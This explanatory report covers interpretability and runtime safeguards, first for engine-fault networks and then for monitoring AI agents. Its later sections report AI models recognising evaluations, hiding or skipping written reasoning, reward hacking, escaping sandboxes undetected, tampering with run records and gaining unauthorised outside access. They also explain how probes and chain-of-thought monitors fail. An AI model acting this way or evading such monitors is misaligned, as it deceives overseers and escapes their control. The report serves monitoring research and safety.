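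### When to replace the network

The evidence supports trying the readable model first on any monitor whose inputs have names, and choosing between it and the network by their errors. An operator should decide in advance how many more missed faults and false alarms are acceptable, rather than how much average accuracy can be lost, and compare the models on engines left out of both models' training data. If an additive model misses 6 faults in 100 where the network misses 5, the operator should replace the network. Not knowing why the network raises an alarm is likely to do more harm than missing one more fault in 100, unless that fault is catastrophic and nothing else would catch it.

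Replacing the network with an additive model also lets anyone check whether the model uses an engine's recorded age, which none of the methods discussed so far could establish. If the model's list of terms doesn't include age, the model doesn't use the recorded age. A sensor that drifts steadily over an engine's life could still act as a proxy for age, but readers could inspect that sensor's curve.

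If the network catches many more faults, discarding it would be hard to defend. The two models can then run side by side. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recordings precede a fault:

| Alarm raised by | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 88 | 60 |
| Network only | 9 | 30 |
| Either | 97 | 90 |

The readable model handles most alarms and gives a reason for each. The network adds 39 alerts, 9 of them real, which the mechanic receives as inspection requests without reasons. The operator must not attach the readable model's reasons to these alerts, because that would use it as a surrogate for the network on the very engines where their predictions differed.

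For images and raw signals, a neural network usually still has to make the predictions. If the operator can retrain it, B-cos layers or a concept bottleneck are worth testing. The model's file should include the results of the leakage and deletion tests along with the model's accuracy.

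## Verified explanations and safeguards that need no explanation

An operator who has to keep an ordinary network can still get some guarantees about it. A program can prove that certain readings were enough to produce an output, and other safeguards limit the harm from a wrong output whether or not anyone knows its cause.

### Readings that are enough to fix the output

A verified explanation is a set of inputs proven to be sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if holding its inputs fixed keeps the prediction the same, however the other inputs vary within stated bounds. For a network that predicts remaining life, "the same" has to mean something like "still below 60 cycles".

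The two-sensor alarm from the discussion of attribution computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and sounds when y is 1. Suppose both sensors read 1 and each reading can vary between 0 and 1. If sensor 1 stays at 1, then 1 − x₁ − x₂ equals −x₂, which is never above zero, so the alarm sounds whatever sensor 2 reads. Sensor 1 alone is therefore a sufficient set, and so is sensor 2. If neither reading is fixed, both can fall to 0 and the alarm stops. Attribution methods gave each sensor 0 or 0.5 depending on the method, whereas the two sufficient sets show that either high reading was enough.

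The result depends on the bounds. If each reading can move by at most 0.5, the two readings always add up to at least 1, and the alarm sounds even when neither is fixed. If the readings can fall to −1, neither sensor is enough alone, and the set has to include both. An engineer should base the bounds on the readings the sensors can actually produce, and report the bounds with the set.

### How a verifier uses the weights

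The verifier uses every weight exactly, but no person has to read any of them. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) translate a network into a logical formula in which the weights are fixed numbers and the inputs are unknowns. They add the condition that the network's answer differs from the original one. If a solver proves that no permitted inputs satisfy the formula, none of those inputs can change the answer.

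To find a small sufficient set, a simple search goes through the inputs one at a time:

1. Start with every input fixed at its actual value.
2. Let one input vary, together with any inputs already freed, and check whether the prediction can change.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave that input free.
4. If the verifier finds values that change the prediction, fix the input again. It belongs to the set.
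5. If the time limit runs out first, fix the input again and mark it as unresolved.

For the alarm, the search can free sensor 2 but then cannot also free sensor 1, so the set contains only sensor 1. If the search starts with sensor 1, the set contains only sensor 2. Testing each sensor separately would wrongly suggest that neither is needed. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* the general problem that two inputs can be irrelevant individually but critical together. They also note that a minimal set, from which no input can be dropped, may not be the smallest possible set. In their example, two inputs form a minimal set although a third input is sufficient by itself.

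To prove that a prediction cannot change, the verifier calculates the range of values that each hidden unit can take. With sensor 1 fixed at 1 and sensor 2 between 0 and 1, the alarm's hidden unit receives a sum between −1 and 0, so it stays off and the output is exactly 1. In a deeper network, these ranges become less precise with each layer. When they are too wide to show whether the prediction can change, the verifier checks two cases separately, one with a chosen unit on and one with it off. Each further split can double the number of cases, so at worst the work grows exponentially.

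### How large the sets are and how long they take

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) speed up this search by testing inputs in batches, reusing earlier calculations and looking for counterexamples close to where the previous search ended. The table gives their average results for networks that recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The allowed change is a share of the range from black to white.

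| Hidden units | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the set | Unresolved pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 71 | Not reported | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.20 | 83 | Not reported | 48 seconds |
| Up to 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| Up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

For the smallest network, testing pixels one at a time took 183 seconds. For the largest, the usual search took about four hours per image and never found a counterexample, so it was unclear which pixels in the set mattered. De Palma and colleagues let the unresolved pixels vary during the rest of the search, which made counterexamples easier to find and identified 207 pixels that can change the prediction.

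A person may learn something from a set of 71 pixels, but a set of 457 covers more than half the image. For small colour photographs, explaining a prediction by the largest network took 733 of 1,024 pixels and almost two hours. The averages for the largest network come from only three images.

Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, speed up the search by using approximate ranges and freeing many inputs at once. For one traffic-sign network, their method found a set of 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while an earlier method took 185 seconds to find a set of 338. The 322-pixel set is still provably sufficient, though a more exact verifier might be able to remove some of its pixels.

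An engine network that reads 630 values has fewer inputs than a digit image, so a verified explanation for a small one might take seconds or minutes. But De Palma and colleagues tested only image classifiers with ReLU units and no memory. The LSTM and the Transformer that Nguyen and colleagues tested on engines are different kinds of network.

In one early aviation trial, *VeriX* (2022) computed verified explanations for a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway from a camera on the wing. The explanations included the white lines, as expected, but also an area at the bottom middle of the picture.

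### What the proof leaves out

A sufficient set does not show what the network computes from the readings or whether its prediction is right, since a network can be provably stable and still wrong. Kolárik and colleagues produce a more informative kind of explanation that can describe relationships between inputs. For the alarm, such an explanation could be x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which covers every case in which the alarm sounds. They acknowledge that the formulas for real networks remain large and complex.

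The bounds usually let every free reading vary independently, so they include combinations that no real engine produces. A reading may be in the set only because of these impossible combinations, which makes the set larger than necessary. The guarantee still holds for real engines within the bounds.

The proof can, however, help show whether a network ignores engine age. An engineer can fix every reading except the recorded age and use the verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the proof covers every route through the network, but only for that engine's readings and the chosen range of ages. The network could still rely on a sensor that acts as a proxy for age.

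A proof may also rule out one mistake when another is more dangerous. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network could most easily confuse with a "no passing" sign, although confusing it with a 60 km/h sign would be far more dangerous. The paper's method finds the inputs most sensitive to the more dangerous confusion and proves that changing those inputs by a set amount cannot cause that confusion. All other inputs stay fixed, so the proof doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the image.

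Finally, verifiers analyse an idealised network, but the installed one rounds its numbers. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks in which such differences trigger misbehaviour only on particular hardware or software. Their attacks worked against every verifier they tested. Such attacks are less of a concern for an operator who trusts the supplier, but rounding is still a reason to be cautious about a proof with a very narrow margin.

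### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network returns an output for any input of the right size, even one that has nothing to do with its task. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that diagnostic systems can produce spurious probabilities for irrelevant images unless something screens them out. A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual each input is and withholds the prediction if the score is too high. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the activations z of one layer:

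D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of the network's activations on the training data, and Σ is their table of variances and covariances. The formula measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 4 adds 16 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where the standard deviation is 4.

The operator can set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 5% of familiar inputs, but cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch, since nobody knows in advance what they will be. The method assumes that an unfamiliar input produces unusual activations, which may be false.

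Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. An engine network trained only on compressor faults might likewise lack features that separate them from fan faults. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence wrongly flag familiar but ambiguous cases and miss unfamiliar ones that the network classifies confidently.

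*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious blind spot, found by testing 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. Doctors sometimes mark skin with ink before photographing a lesion. For a network trained on pictures without ink, the Mahalanobis detector scored 31.5% higher at detecting red ink than black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions. The researchers attribute this to directions in which the activations already vary widely, because the detector's formula discounts large deviations there. Removing those directions reduced the problem for several detectors.

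Easy tests can hide such weaknesses. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 foreign images, such as photographs and X-rays. The detector wrongly flagged one scan and caught every foreign image, but with only 50 foreign images, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%. The test also left out brain CT scans and damaged MRI images, which would be harder to catch.

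A network can be wrong about a familiar input and right about an unfamiliar one, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the flight is within the conditions the system was designed for, the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether this particular network is likely to fail on the image.

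*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes the last check, which discards a prediction if the features it relies on are missing from the network's layers. This could catch an image that looks normal but produces a confident, unsupported answer. Unlike the other checks, it requires someone to identify those features first.

### Putting a band around each prediction

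Conformal prediction turns a network's past errors into a range for its next prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). An airline could use it as follows:

1. Set aside 99 engines whose remaining life is known and that the network did not train on.
2. Take one prediction for each engine and record the size of its error in cycles.
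3. Sort the errors and call the 90th smallest q.
4. For a new engine, report the prediction plus or minus q.

If q is 30 cycles, a prediction of 54 becomes a range of 24 to 84. If we rank the new engine's error with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and in those cases the range contains the engine's true life. This guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, though the range will then be wide. It requires the new engine to be like another random draw from the same source as the 99, a condition called exchangeability.

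In general, for n engines and an allowed miss rate of α, the method uses the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. To guard against late warnings, the airline could instead rank the engines by predicted life minus true life. Subtracting the 90th smallest difference from a new prediction gives a lower limit, and the true life should fall below it at most 10% of the time.

A stricter guarantee needs more engines for calibration. The rule in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% band, 99 for a 99% band and 999 for a 99.9% band. Few operators have that many records of a rare fault.

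The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 engines that the airline might have drawn. According to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the true rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution. For 99 engines this is Beta(90, 10), so nine sets in ten have a true rate between about 85% and 94%.

Average coverage can be high even when coverage is poor for the engines that matter most, those close to failure. If one engine in ten is close to failure, a band could reach 90% overall by containing the true life for 94% of the other engines but only 54% of those close to failure. Calculating a separate q for engines with short predicted lives would reveal this, if there are enough such engines.

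Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) note in *ConfGuard* that Javanmardi and Hüllermeier have applied conformal prediction to the simulated C-MAPSS engines. Arunkumar and colleagues also point out that inputs from the same engine overlap. A network that reads 30 cycles at a time makes a new prediction after every flight, so two consecutive inputs share 29 cycles. The calibration therefore has to treat each engine as a single case rather than count its hundreds of predictions separately.

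### Independent sensors and models

If two monitors each miss 5% of faults and their misses are independent, 0.25% of faults get past both. If they share four of every five misses, 4% get past both, and the second monitor adds little. Two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to miss the same faults, as are two temperature sensors on the same power supply. Adding a second monitor that can trigger the alarm on its own also adds false alarms. If each monitor has a 2% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is almost 4%.

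On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow, although the aircraft had two. False readings activated MCAS before both fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. The same comparison would work if MCAS were a neural network, and nobody would have to explain the network's output.

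Dario and colleagues describe such checks as well established where engineers can measure the system's state in another way. These checks are harder to arrange for a camera-based network, which often does a job that no simple alternative can do.

### Handing over to something simpler

A fallback is a simple, well-tested procedure that takes over when a limit is crossed. For an engine monitor, it could be a decision by a human planner or an inspection at a fixed interval. If the switch happens in time, the harm is no greater than the fallback would allow by itself. The safeguard fails if the problem occurs without crossing the limit, or if the fallback cannot handle the situation.

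Arunkumar and colleagues tested a limit based on a physical fact about the C-MAPSS engines. Remaining life never rises, and below the cap it falls by one cycle per flight. If a network predicts 80 cycles, it should predict about 70 after ten more flights. A prediction of 95 would mean that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, whatever the reason. When a prediction departs too far from the engine's history, their monitor withholds it and passes the case to a human planner.

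The monitor was meant to hand over at most 5% of ordinary cases. It handed over 14% on the simplest subset, FD001, when the limit was set as if every prediction were a separate case. With the limit calibrated on whole engines, it handed over 2.7% across all 10,196 C-MAPSS test cases. This calibration needs at least 19 engines, and the 5% is an average that some engines may exceed. The check also misses a constant error, so a network that always predicts 40 cycles too many but counts down correctly never breaks the rule.

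Fallbacks create extra work. At a rate of 2.7%, a fleet of 100 engines making two flights a day would send about five ordinary cases a day to the planner. Inspections at fixed intervals often lead to unnecessary repairs, as Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime*. They propose a system for ships in which either a person or the system itself acts on a predicted failure, but it is still a conceptual design.

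### When the fleet or the network changes

Most of these guarantees depend on future engines resembling past ones. If an airline starts flying a dusty route, its compressors may wear in a way that the 99 calibration engines never did, and the 90% guarantee would no longer apply. If the change follows known operating conditions, the airline can calibrate a separate band for each condition. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* also mentions a version that weights calibration cases differently, but it requires knowing roughly how the population has changed.

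The airline can look for unknown changes by counting misses. If the band's true coverage is 90%, the airline should expect about 5 misses among 50 engines. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only about one in 300 such groups, so if the airline sees that many, it should stop relying on the band and investigate.

This count depends on knowing how long each engine would have lasted, which is harder to learn when the monitor works. If mechanics repair every engine that receives a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have failed after 20 cycles or 80. Inspection reports can confirm wear, but not exactly how far off the prediction was. The engines that run to failure are a biased sample, because the monitor missed most of them.

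Retraining on recent data may fix the network's errors, but the old proofs then apply only to a network that is no longer in use. The old errors also no longer give a valid band, and the unfamiliar-input detector needs a new average and spread. De Palma and colleagues cite a method that reuses earlier verification work when a network changes only slightly, which could reduce the work needed for new proofs. To calculate a new band, the airline needs engines that were not used for retraining, so it has to hold back some of its newest and most valuable recordings.

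### What is left for an accident investigator

Suppose the network predicts that an engine will last 90 more cycles, with a 90% band of 60 to 120, and the engine fails after 20. The guarantee allows one miss in ten, so it doesn't explain why this one happened. Critics can fairly object that even if a system is safe on average, an investigator may be unable to explain an accident or judge whether it will happen again. Being unable to judge whether it will happen again is the more serious problem, because every engine in the fleet may be using the same network.

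The safeguards leave evidence if the operator keeps records. An investigator can check whether the detector flagged the readings, whether the band had recently missed too often, whether a second sensor disagreed and whether anyone overrode a limit. Any of these checks could reveal a failed assumption that the airline can correct without examining the network's internals.

Investigators can also run experiments to find the conditions that cause failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) examines an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. The researchers' software searched a flight simulator for conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. They then used the results to debug the system and retrain the network.

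Verified explanations suit accident investigations better than live alarms, because an investigator can wait an hour for the computation. A verifier could search for a small set of the failed engine's readings that was enough to keep the prediction above 60 cycles. If the engine's age alone was enough, the investigator would have strong evidence that the network relied on a shortcut.

Even so, the investigator may never learn why the network treated those readings as a sign of health. That is a poor reason to reject a monitor that prevents many failures, since the airline would have more accidents without it. The objection is much stronger where nobody can safely recreate the failure or simulate it realistically, as with many patients. In those cases, being able to trace a single error may justify choosing a readable model that misses slightly more faults.

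## Monitoring AI systems through their internal activity

Many large language models now work as agents that browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their operators need to know when an agent does something it shouldn't, but they can't look inside the model to check whether a warning was right, as a mechanic can with an engine.

The operator of an AI agent that may take hundreds of steps mostly wants to know whether to stop any of them, whereas a mechanic using an engine-monitoring network wants to know why it produced a single number. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition doesn't require an explanation of how the network computed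 each step, so a detector that is right often enough would meet it.

A language model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas an engine wears at the same rate with or without a sensor. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives two examples. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about a language model than about an engine-monitoring network.

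### Reading the model's written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the easiest evidence to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have a second AI agent check the first one's actions and reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, called reading the reasoning a promising but imperfect safeguard and warned that it might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

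Written reasoning is still an output of the network, not a record of its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. A monitor reading the text could have detected the wrong answer but would have found no explanation for it.

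Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works best when the model must write down its steps to solve a hard problem and has little control over which steps it leaves out. Both conditions are weakening. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little such control. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more capable. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture let models solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI describes the ability to solve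 problems without written reasoning and control over that reasoning as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

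These tests measure what models can do on request, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Planning a long sabotage without writing anything down may be much harder than solving a maths problem that way. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own run records, but METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any had altered the written reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

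Monitors that check only a model's actions are also missing more than they did with earlier models. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

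### Probes that run while the model works

When a model's text and actions reveal less, its activations are the main evidence left. A linear probe, which is a small classifier, can score them at every step with very little extra computing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a language model reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

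Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for reward hacking, or getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The researchers ran three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Their examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions word for word, so counting only attacks on the grading software would probably give a much lower rate.

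They looked for a signal of this behaviour by comparing average activations on simple, artificial code examples with and without it. They then searched for the internet texts that produced the strongest signal. One text described computers designed to be fast only in speed tests, and another described a mapping program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The resulting probes caught cases that a monitor reading the chain of thought had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

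An alarm can be useful even if the network does not use the information that the probe detects, as long as the signal appears when the network cheats and seldom appears otherwise. The second condition could fail because the internet texts discuss cheating but are not examples of it, so an agent honestly summarising an article on exam fraud might also set off the probe. An operator has to measure how often this happens before relying on the probe's alarms.

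### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. Unlike a probe, it describes an activation in words without anyone specifying what to look for. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

1. The researchers record h, the list of numbers at one layer for one token, from the model they are studying.
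2. They insert h into the verbalizer's input, where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description and computes its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both language models to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ over a large collection of texts.

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, because the right answer, h, is known. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, so it becomes more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to a smaller error. The researchers measure success by

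share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. Before the main training, the researchers fine-tuned both language models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which typically gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

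#### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The score does not depend on whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved, so the two language models had in effect developed a private code. To check the finished autoencoders for such codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The share explained fell only slightly, which suggests that the words' ordinary meaning carried most of the information.

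A readable description can also contain false details that help the reconstructor. One autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty, although the text never referred to them. A reconstructor given this title will probably produce numbers typical of text about Korean history, which are close to the correct ones. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check any single claim reliably.

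The verbalizer's description may also include information that comes from the verbalizer itself rather than from the activations, a risk that Fel and colleagues warn about when one model reads another's activations. The risk is serious here because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers could test for this by giving the verbalizer activations from an earlier version of the model that had never learned a particular fact. If the description still mentioned the fact, it would have come from the verbalizer.

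Even a share explained of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and that 30% may include what the operator most needs to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because thematic and recurring claims were true more often. However, they could check only claims about the text, since there is no known correct answer against which to check claims about what a model was planning.

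#### What the descriptions have revealed

The descriptions are most convincing when someone has acted on one and found evidence that supports it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

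They also tested descriptions by editing them. In the odd-number experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty", ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change to the activations had less effect. A similar edit, meant to change the model's planned rhyme word, worked only about half the time.

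In the hardest test, an AI model audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to find the root cause of its behavior. Researchers had trained the audited model to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. According to the news site Noqta, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time, though baselines succeeded less than 3% of the time. When auditors could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, they did well without an autoencoder, and adding one did not help.

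The researchers also knew to choose a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had found the relevant concept there. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer referred to individual biases but not to the concept that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

### Hit rates, false alarms and rare events

A monitor's hit rate is the share of bad actions that trigger its alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger it. Both rates matter whether the monitor uses text or activations, but when bad actions are rare, the usefulness of the alerts depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

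Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million actions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad actions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are real. A perfect hit rate would barely change this. To make half the alerts real, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000.

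In general, if p is the share of actions that are bad, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

At the lowest rate of reward hacking that Goodfire found, half of all runs, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct. A probe could therefore work well for detecting cheating on tests, where cheating is common, but give reviewers too many false alarms to handle if used to look for rare sabotage.

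A second check can raise the share of alerts that are real. Suppose a slower monitor reviews every alert, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 89 real and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are real, but the system now misses 11 bad actions instead of one. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but legitimate security testing might look like an attack to both.

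Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, carried out after the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these; a person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The other flags were not false alarms in the strict sense, because the first stage screened for internet access rather than misconduct.

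Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four cases are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 47%. A monitor also cannot catch incidents in records it never receives. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because an automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their autoencoder to detect transcripts in which Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. With so few sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%. Checking more tokens also raises the chance of a false alarm. If one description in 1,000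 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts.

The detector flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model's text never mentioned a test. But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the detector flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's text did, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests rather than to estimate how often the model recognises one.

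AISI took a similar approach with a monitor for cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated the miss rate from examples people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI reports the amount of cheating it found as a lower bound.

### When training changes the signal

A developer with a probe for cheating could train the model until the probe stops firing. This can make the probe useless, because training may change the activations it reads without removing the behaviour. The developer then could not tell whether the cheating had stopped or the probe no longer worked. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, which can include directions the probe does not measure. Fel and colleagues do not attribute the probe's failure to an intent by the model to hide its cheating.

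In most of the experiments, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model recovered the signal. The original probe also remained largely reliable when training used its score only to decide which outputs to reward, without directly adjusting the activations to lower the score. In some cases, the information survived only in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

Operators should therefore refit and retest their probes after every round of training, even if the old ones still seem to work. Refitting requires new, reliably labelled examples of the behaviour. These may be hard to find if operators relied on the old probe to find them, so they would benefit from keeping a second source of evidence that has not been used in training.

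### From full explanation to monitoring

The day after AISI published its primer, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable components, which is also the goal of parameter decomposition. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier.

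One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

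Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. AISI's primer cautions about monitoring in general, because many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Operators have good reason to pause an agent or call in a person when a probe raises an alarm, but little reason to give the agent more access just because no alarm has sounded.

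An alarm alone is not enough for an investigation, because the developer has to find the cause of a problem before fixing it. In one of Anthropic's cases, researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed, which could have been deception. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they referred to deception only at the point where it gave the answer. The researchers then used a slower method to trace which internal features had influenced the output, and confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance and that this result had more influence on its output than the tool's result.
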